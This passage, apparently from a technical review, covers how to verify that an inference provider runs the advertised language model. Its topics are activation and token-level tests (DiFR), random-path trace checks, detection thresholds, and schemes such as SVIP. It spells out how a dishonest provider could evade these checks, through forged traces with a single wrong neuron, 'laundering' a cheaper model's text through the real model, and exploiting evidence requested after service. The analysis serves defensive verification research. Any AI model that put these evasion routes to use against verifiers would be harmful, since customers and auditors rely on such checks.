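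Karvonen and colleagues measured the variation between honest set-ups. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B in five of them. The reference was a single H200 graphics card with the serving software vLLM. The others were four H200s sharing the work, one A100, four A100s, and an H200 with HuggingFace's software. Scores from honest set-ups form a calibration pool, and the verifier suspects a provider only if its scores are higher than the pool's.

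They then ran versions with a known fault. One had 4-bit weights, and another kept the original weights but used 8-bit numbers for the *key–value cache*. A language model stores attention results for earlier tokens in this cache to avoid recomputing them.

The team developed two tests, and in both the verifier runs $M$ on the prompt and the provider's reply. The first, Activation-DiFR, compares activations. Sending thousands of them for every token would take too much bandwidth, so the provider and the verifier use the same random matrix $P$ to reduce them to a few numbers. If $a$ is the provider's list of activations and $\hat a$ is the verifier's, the score is

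$$d = \lVert Pa - P\hat a \rVert_2$$

Such a *random projection* shrinks most distances by about the same factor, so a difference that is large relative to the numerical noise between honest runs usually stays large relative to that noise. The provider can't easily prepare for only part of the comparison, because every activation contributes to every projected number.

The second test, Token-DiFR, needs only the reply, but the provider must use a random seed that the verifier knows. The software uses the seed to generate a random number $g_i$ for each token, adds it to the token's logit $\ell_i$, and picks the token with the highest total:

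$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

where $T$ is the temperature. The verifier computes the same totals and measures how far the provider's token falls below the top one. Suppose the verifier gets 5.20 for "Queens" and 5.15 for "New". If the provider chose "New", the gap is 0.05, which rounding could easily explain. A gap of 3 would be much more suspicious. The verifier limits the effect of extreme gaps and then averages over many tokens.

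When the seed is shared, an honest provider and the verifier usually pick the same token more than 98% of the time, so a provider has little freedom over which tokens it returns. Without the seed, a provider running a 4-bit copy can lower the temperature until the average surprisal of its replies matches $M$'s. On Llama-3.1-8B, this adjustment made a test based on average surprisal almost useless, but Token-DiFR still detected the copy.

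### Reading the detection scores

The results are given as an *AUC*, or "area under the curve". The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. The AUC equals the chance that a random batch of tokens from the faulty version scores higher than a random honest batch, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. For example, if three honest batches score 1, 2 and 3, and three faulty ones score 2.5, 4 and 5, the faulty batch scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89.

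An ordinary AUC takes in every threshold, including ones that would accuse many honest providers. Karvonen's team therefore also calculated a version restricted to thresholds with at most 1% false alarms. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the most difficult of the three models:

| Test | Tokens | 4-bit weights: AUC | 4-bit weights: AUC, at most 1% false alarms | 8-bit cache: AUC | 8-bit cache: AUC, at most 1% false alarms |
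|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 1 | 0.991 | 0.666 | 0.921 | 0.512 |
| Activations | 2 | 0.9997 | 0.985 | 0.951 | 0.571 |
| Activations | 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Text and seed | 300 | 0.9993 | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
| Text and seed | 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.930 |

The verifier can detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from 2 tokens using activations, or from 300 tokens using the text and seed. The restricted AUC is more relevant to a verifier who wants to avoid false accusations. With one token, it is only 0.666, even though the ordinary AUC is 0.991. If the team scaled the restricted AUC in the usual way, 0.666 corresponds to catching only about a third of the faulty batches.

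These numbers suggest that a verifier could check a single answer, which tests on the text alone can't do. But the team drew the tokens in each batch at random from a whole run, while a customer's 300 tokens all come from one reply. Some replies contain far fewer close choices between tokens than others, so a reliable verdict on a single answer may take more than 300 tokens.

Detection was easier on Llama-3.1-8B, and pooling the honest set-ups hardly reduced it. The verifier could identify 4-bit weights from the text and seed after 100 to 500 tokens, and an 8-bit cache after 1,000 to 5,000. With activations, it needed one to four tokens for 4-bit weights and about four for an 8-bit cache.

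### When an honest provider looks worse than a copy

Qwen3-30B-A3B was harder because its honest runs differed so much. It is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and other customers' requests can influence which ones. Karvonen and colleagues couldn't tell whether this or the serving software caused the variation. The table compares runs of the model with the verifier's own results:

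| Run | Average gap in Token-DiFR | Same token as the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, one H200 (reference) | 0.00 | 99.9% |
| Honest, one A100 | 0.02 | 97% |
| Honest, HuggingFace software | 0.06 | 95% |
| 8-bit weights | 0.01 | 97% |
| 8-bit cache | 0.02 | 96% |
| 4-bit weights | 0.05 | 93% |

The honest HuggingFace run has a larger average gap than the 4-bit copy, and the A100 run's average gap is no smaller than that of either 8-bit version. The team left the HuggingFace runs out of the main results for this model, arguing that such large differences shouldn't count as noise. With those runs included, the test could still detect 4-bit weights. The 4-bit copy disagreed with the verifier more often, while the HuggingFace run's disagreements had larger gaps, and limiting extreme gaps reduces their influence. But the 8-bit cache became hard to distinguish from honest runs.

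Statistics can't determine which set-ups count as the advertised model, so the verifier has to decide. Guo and colleagues, who calibrate their thresholds on 200 prompts from each dataset, treat bfloat16 as honest and 8-bit floating point as cheating, but some providers openly sell 8-bit versions. When Karvonen's team audited five public Llama-3.1-8B services, SiliconFlow, which advertised an 8-bit version, scored close to a local 8-bit copy. Three other services differed more from the reference, but two of them used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference.

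The choice of threshold also explains a weakness of TOPLOC, which records the largest activations in the last hidden layer. Its developers used one set of thresholds for all models, but a threshold loose enough for a noisy model is too loose for a stable one. Karvonen's team reports that the shared thresholds miss small changes such as quantisation. When the team fitted a threshold to each model instead, the same records revealed 4-bit weights within a few tokens.

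The same trade-off affects model files, because quantising the same model on different computers can produce slightly different files. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) describes a threshold set at the largest difference between honestly produced files across five pairs of computing environments. This threshold detected every file in which at least 0.2% of the weights had been altered. Smaller changes could go undetected, and the size of the changes that can be missed grows as the verifier allows for more environments.

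### Re-running the model or checking a path

Both DiFR tests require the verifier to run $M$, which the random-path test avoids. Karvonen's team notes that processing a finished reply is typically three to five times faster than generating it, so the verification overhead would be 20% to 33% of the original running time. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025), which also calibrates thresholds for comparing activations across different cards, estimates an overhead of only about 1%. But this estimate omits the work of processing the reply, because the formula divides the length of the prompt by the combined length of the prompt and reply.

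The extra computing lets the verifier compare thousands of activations at once and set a much finer threshold. Suppose honest mismatches at single neurons follow a bell curve with a typical size of 1, and a substitute's mismatches are slightly larger, at 1.2. To keep false alarms below one path in 1,200, the random-path test has to accept any mismatch up to about 4.6. A path of 192 checks then catches the substitute only 2.5% of the time. A verifier who compares all 4,096 activations in a layer can instead average the squared mismatches. This average is about 1 for an honest provider and 1.44 for the substitute. It varies randomly by only 0.02 to 0.03, so the verifier is very unlikely to confuse the two.

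The random-path test could use this idea. If the verifier averaged the squared mismatches along the path instead of rejecting the trace at the first large one, the same 192 checks would catch the substitute about 70% of the time without more false alarms. Anchuri and colleagues don't consider such a rule. The rule would require good measurements of honest noise at each layer, and the benefit would be smaller if the mismatches along a path were correlated.

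Averaging can't help if the local checks contain no mismatch. A provider that quantises only the key–value cache leaves all of $M$'s weights unchanged, so every local check on a layer of weights shows only ordinary rounding error. Only a local check on attention, which the formula for local checks leaves out, could reveal the change. A verifier who re-runs $M$ will see the accumulated effect in later activations, although on Qwen3-30B-A3B this took about 16 tokens.

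Lightly fine-tuned copies may be even harder to detect, and Karvonen's team didn't test any. Some of the fine-tuning changes could disappear when the provider stores the model in bfloat16. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.4% to 0.8% apart, so a weight that fine-tuning changes by 0.1% rounds back to its original value. A provider can avoid this by storing the fine-tuned additions separately from the original weights, but the resulting mismatches could still be smaller than the rounding error in the activations.

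## Providers that forge a trace

Most of the evidence so far concerns providers that submit the real trace of the model they ran. Others may choose to forge one, and a provider running a smaller model has to. Anchuri and colleagues tried several kinds of forgery, and none was as close to $M$'s trace as they thought it would need to be to succeed. But their measurements don't show how often a verifier would reject the forged traces. Some providers don't need to forge a trace, because they can get a genuine one from $M$ for text that another model wrote.

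### The forgery experiments

Two of the tests tried to reconstruct activations from a model's output using gradient descent. One used a small network that identifies iris species, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and the other used the chat version of Llama-2-7B. A third test worked backwards through the iris network by inverting its weight matrices. The last swapped the scores of Llama's most and least likely next tokens and adjusted the activations to match.

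The team reported the results as separation values, the measure it had used to compare ResNet-18 and Llama models:

| Attempt | Model | Amount of testing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Iris network | 125 inputs, 50 rounds each | No attempt had a mean separation below 0.001 at every layer |
| Reconstruction | Llama-2-7B chat | About 3.5 million paths | Lowest path average 0.373 |
| Matrix inversion | Iris network | 120 inputs, three methods | None within 0.0001 at every layer; 73.3% within 0.1 |
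| Altered output scores | Llama-2-7B chat | 25 prompts | Lowest path average 0.031 |

In the Iris reconstructions, the output layer met the 0.001 threshold 78.6% of the time, but the first hidden layer never did. The matrix-inversion results depend heavily on the threshold. About 12% of those attempts were within 0.01 at every layer, and 73.3% were within 0.1, which is a generous allowance because the network's inputs lie between 0 and 1. More worryingly, inversion succeeded when the network used a reversible function $\phi$. It failed with the usual $\phi$, which sets negative sums to zero and so destroys information. Anchuri and colleagues expect inversion to be harder on language models but didn't test it on one.

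As with ResNet-18, these figures measure the distance from $M$'s honest trace, not how often local checks fail. In the small network used earlier to explain commitments, for example, the honest trace has $h_1 = 3$, $h_2 = 1$ and an output of 5, and the forged one has $h_1 = 5$, $h_2 = 1$ and an output of 7. The average separation is 1 on both possible paths, but the path through $h_2$ passes every check and the path through $h_1$ fails.

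A forger claiming a wrong output would be caught if it reached zero separation, which Anchuri and colleagues treat as the forger's goal. With zero separation at the output layer, $M$'s weights turn the claimed hidden activations into $M$'s own output, so the false output fails its local check. As the team describes them, the reconstruction tests also started from $M$'s own output. They show how hard it is to recover the honest activations from the right answer, rather than how hard it is to make a wrong answer look consistent.

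The Llama reconstructions were also poor imitations of the chat model's trace. Their median separation from it was 0.410, compared with about 0.105 for the real trace of the Llama-2 base model, so a provider would have come much closer by submitting the base model's trace. The altered-output attempts came closer, with a median of 0.039, but the team doesn't report how many of them produced the altered scores.

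The 3.5 million paths for the Llama reconstructions again amount to less evidence than they appear to, because they come from at most 750 forged traces, all for one model. That maximum assumes 30 attempts for each of the 25 prompts used in the count of paths, but the description mentions only 22 prompts. For the altered outputs, the description gives 10 attempts per prompt, but the count uses 30.

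A more useful experiment would count how many neurons in each layer of each forged trace fail their local checks. The formula for the random-path test would then give the rejection rate, which can't be calculated from the existing results. Anchuri and colleagues claim resistance only to the strategies they tried and write that "stronger attacks may exist".

### One wrong neuron in a wide layer

A trace with one inconsistent neuron in a layer of 4,096 is still consistent along 99.98% of paths, and that share is larger in a wider layer. This counts against Anchuri and colleagues' argument that forgery gets harder as networks get deeper and wider, because the trace has to be consistent along more paths.

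The forger has to recompute everything after the changed neuron to limit the trace to one inconsistency. The forgery takes about as much computing as running $M$ honestly, so a provider that only wants to save money gains nothing. A provider with another motive, such as returning an answer that $M$ would refuse to give, might still forge a trace.

If the tampering is confined to one neuron in a layer of width $N$, a single random path finds it with probability at most $1/N$. With $k$ independent paths, the chance is at most

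$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{1}{N}\Big)^k$$

For $N = 4{,}096$ and the estimated 3.4 MB per path, the costs are:

| Chance of detection | Independent paths | Total proof size |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,800 | 10 GB |
| 95% | 12,300 | 42 GB |
| 99% | 18,900 | 64 GB |

Independent paths often check the same neuron twice. A verifier that avoids repeats needs only about 3,900 paths for a 95% chance of finding a single wrong neuron, but those paths still total 13 GB, roughly the size of the model. The verifier would also redo 95% of the layer's arithmetic, because the chance of finding the wrong neuron can't exceed the share of neurons checked.

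These figures also assume that the verifier knows which token's row to check. A table for 64 tokens has 262,144 entries. If the wrong entry could be anywhere and the verifier picks rows at random, it needs about 785,000 independent paths for a 95% chance of detection.

Besides checking more paths, Anchuri and colleagues suggest *adaptive sampling*, which would mainly check the layers or neurons most sensitive to tampering. They mention partial results but give no figures. If the verifier checked only the most sensitive 10% of neurons in each layer, it would be ten times as likely to find tampering there, and would need about 1,200 paths and 4.2 GB for 95% detection. But a forger who knows the rule can tamper with the other 90%. The method would work only if changes to those neurons couldn't produce the answer the forger wants, or if the verifier sometimes checked them too.

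Lim and Yong explain why stronger checks at each sampled point don't help. Their scheme, like the random-path test, samples the trace as it stands, without spreading each error to many places. An *error-correcting code* does spread errors this way. For example, we can encode two activations, $h_1$ and $h_2$, as the values of $h_1 + h_2 t$ at $t = 0, 1, 2, 3$. The pair (3, 1) becomes 3, 4, 5, 6, and (3, 2) becomes 3, 5, 7, 9. The original pairs differ in one of two places, and the encoded lists differ in three of four. Solberg's full proof system uses a code of this general kind, but the code alone doesn't show that the activations follow from the weights.

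Lim and Yong describe a known way to check a whole matrix product at once, which may suit open models. If the provider claims that $Y = XW$, the verifier picks a random vector $r$ and compares $Yr$ with $X(Wr)$. The two almost always differ if even one entry in $Y$ is wrong. The verifier needs the weights to compute $Wr$, and the provider would have to commit to the products, a step that Anchuri and colleagues' scheme omits to save time. Rounding also limits the method. In a row of 4,096 entries, the combined rounding error is about 64 times that of one entry, so a wrong entry would have to be off by perhaps 200 times the usual rounding error to stand out clearly. A change large enough to alter the answer through one neuron may well be that large.

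A scheme can also be designed to catch only larger amounts of tampering. *FlashProve-Next* guarantees detection only when the incorrect share of the computation, or of the generated tokens, reaches a public threshold. With the default of 50%, a proof needs 315 samples, and a provider that tampers with slightly less than half can pass every time. Lowering the threshold to 10% takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work. A threshold is reasonable against a provider that sends whole requests to a cheaper model, since every part of the computation is then wrong, but it offers little protection against someone who changes one word in a medical answer.

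### A genuine trace for another model's text

A language model can process text it didn't write, so a provider can have a cheap model write a reply and then run $M$ over the prompt and reply together. This produces a genuine trace of $M$. The trace passes all the local checks, its input layer matches the text, and its logits are the ones $M$ computes at each position, even though the cheap model wrote the reply the customer received.

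*FlashProve-Next* calls this practice *laundering*. Even full soundness doesn't rule it out if the "output" is the list of next-token probabilities, because those probabilities are correct. Karvonen and colleagues say that evidence from activations proves "reconstructability" rather than "generation authenticity". It shows that $M$ can reproduce the activations from the text, not that $M$ generated the text.

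Laundering can still save money, because processing a finished text is three to five times faster than generating it. If a cheaper model costs 10% as much to run as $M$, writing the reply with that model and then processing it with $M$ costs roughly 30% to 43% as much as generating the reply with $M$.

The verifier therefore has to check the step from logits to tokens separately. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a language model trained with replies generated on many independently run computers, includes a statistical check for this. If $M$ wrote the reply, the probabilities it gives to the tokens should cluster near 1. If a smaller model wrote the reply and $M$ only processed it, a second cluster appears near 0, from tokens that $M$ would hardly ever have chosen. The check needs enough tokens to show the pattern and, like API-TAIL, will be less effective against a substitute that writes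 much like $M$.

A shared random seed, as in Karvonen's Token-DiFR, gives a stricter check. Suppose an honest provider's tokens differ from the verifier's at 2% of positions and a substitute's at 15%. If positions are independent and the verifier rejects a provider when 8 or more of 100 positions differ, it wrongly rejects an honest provider about 0.1% of the time and misses the substitute about 1% of the time. The provider must not choose the seed, because it could try many seeds and keep the reply it likes best.

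This check relies on correct logits. A provider can make a different token win the draw by falsifying one logit in the trace, and a random path is unlikely to start from that logit's output neuron. The verifier can reduce this risk by always checking the logit of the returned token. But the provider could instead lower the logit of the token that should have won, and the verifier can't identify that token without computing the true logits.

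If every token passes the seed check, the customer gets the reply that $M$ would have written, no matter which model proposed the tokens. Many services openly use *speculative decoding*, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. *FlashProve-Next* notes that laundering in which all the final tokens follow the sampling rule is legitimate speculative decoding.

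A provider can also save money by ending replies early, and a shortened reply still has a valid trace. *INTELLECT-2* therefore requires every reply to end with the model's end-of-text token or reach the maximum length. With a shared seed, the verifier can also check that $M$ would have produced the end-of-text token at that point.

### Evidence requested after the answer

The timing of the evidence matters because a provider that knows which queries the verifier will check needs to run $M$ only on those. Suppose again that a substitute costs 10% as much as $M$, and the verifier asks for evidence on one query in a thousand, after the customer has received the answer. The provider can answer every query with the substitute and run $M$ only when the verifier asks. This costs about 10.1% as much as honest service, and the provider passes every check that uses only activations.

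The dispute over *SVIP* concerns this problem. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposed a check that takes the customer less than 0.01 seconds and doesn't require running $M$. The provider puts the prompt's final hidden activations through a small extra network and returns a short vector. The customer uses the vector to predict a label that depends on the prompt and a secret. The networks are trained on $M$'s activations, so the prediction should be accurate only if the provider used $M$.

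In tests with five advertised models of 13 to 70 billion weights, the check wrongly rejected the advertised model on 3.0% to 4.4% of queries. It accepted substitutes of up to 7 billion weights on at most 2.4% of queries. If the check used no secret, a provider could work out the expected label and invent a matching vector, an attack that succeeded 99.90% of the time. The secret prevents this, but a trusted platform must distribute and keep replacing the secrets. Sun and colleagues suggest a new secret every 400 to 600 queries and full retraining after 200,000 secrets. An attacker who had collected that many secrets, along with the encoded forms sent to providers, could recover 12% to 40% of new ones.

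As Sun and colleagues describe *SVIP*, the provider returns the vector with the answer, so it can't benefit from knowing which queries the verifier will check. Liu, however, objects that *SVIP* requests its evidence after service, which would let a provider use a substitute to answer customers and $M$ to answer the verifier. Even if the vector comes with the answer, a related weakness remains because the vector depends on the prompt and not on the reply. At best, it shows that $M$ processed the prompt.

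Liu tested 11 substitutes against an *SVIP*-style check and against the feature traces described earlier, which the provider commits to first. The *SVIP*-style check accepted all 11, and the commit-first check rejected all 11. This result follows largely from the set-up. The provider ran $M$ to answer the *SVIP*-style check, so it was bound to pass, but in the commit-first check it committed to the substitute's features. A provider that ran $M$ before committing would have passed the commit-first check too.

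Liu acknowledges that the commitment doesn't prove that the features came from the text the customer received. The defence is that forging a trace saves the provider little. On Liu's system, running $M$ alongside the substitute took 97% as long as honest service. But that figure comes from one system and doesn't account for parallel hardware. If the provider lets the substitute finish the reply and then processes it with $M$ in one pass, the earlier estimate of 30% to 43% may be more accurate.

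Committing beforehand still makes cheating much more expensive. In the example, the provider's costs rise from about 10% of the honest level to between 30% and 43%, because it has to run $M$ on every query instead of one in a thousand. Guo and colleagues also have the provider send a commitment to its logits with every answer, before the auditor reveals which queries were audits. They estimate that storage would be only about 1 KB per token, even for the largest open models.

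The commitment also has to include the reply. In a simulated service run by Lim and Yong, the provider changed the first token of an answer after producing the proof, and the verifier rejected the altered answer. If the provider also has to use a seed it didn't choose, it can't commit to a cheap model's reply and pass unless nearly all the tokens are ones $M$ would have generated.
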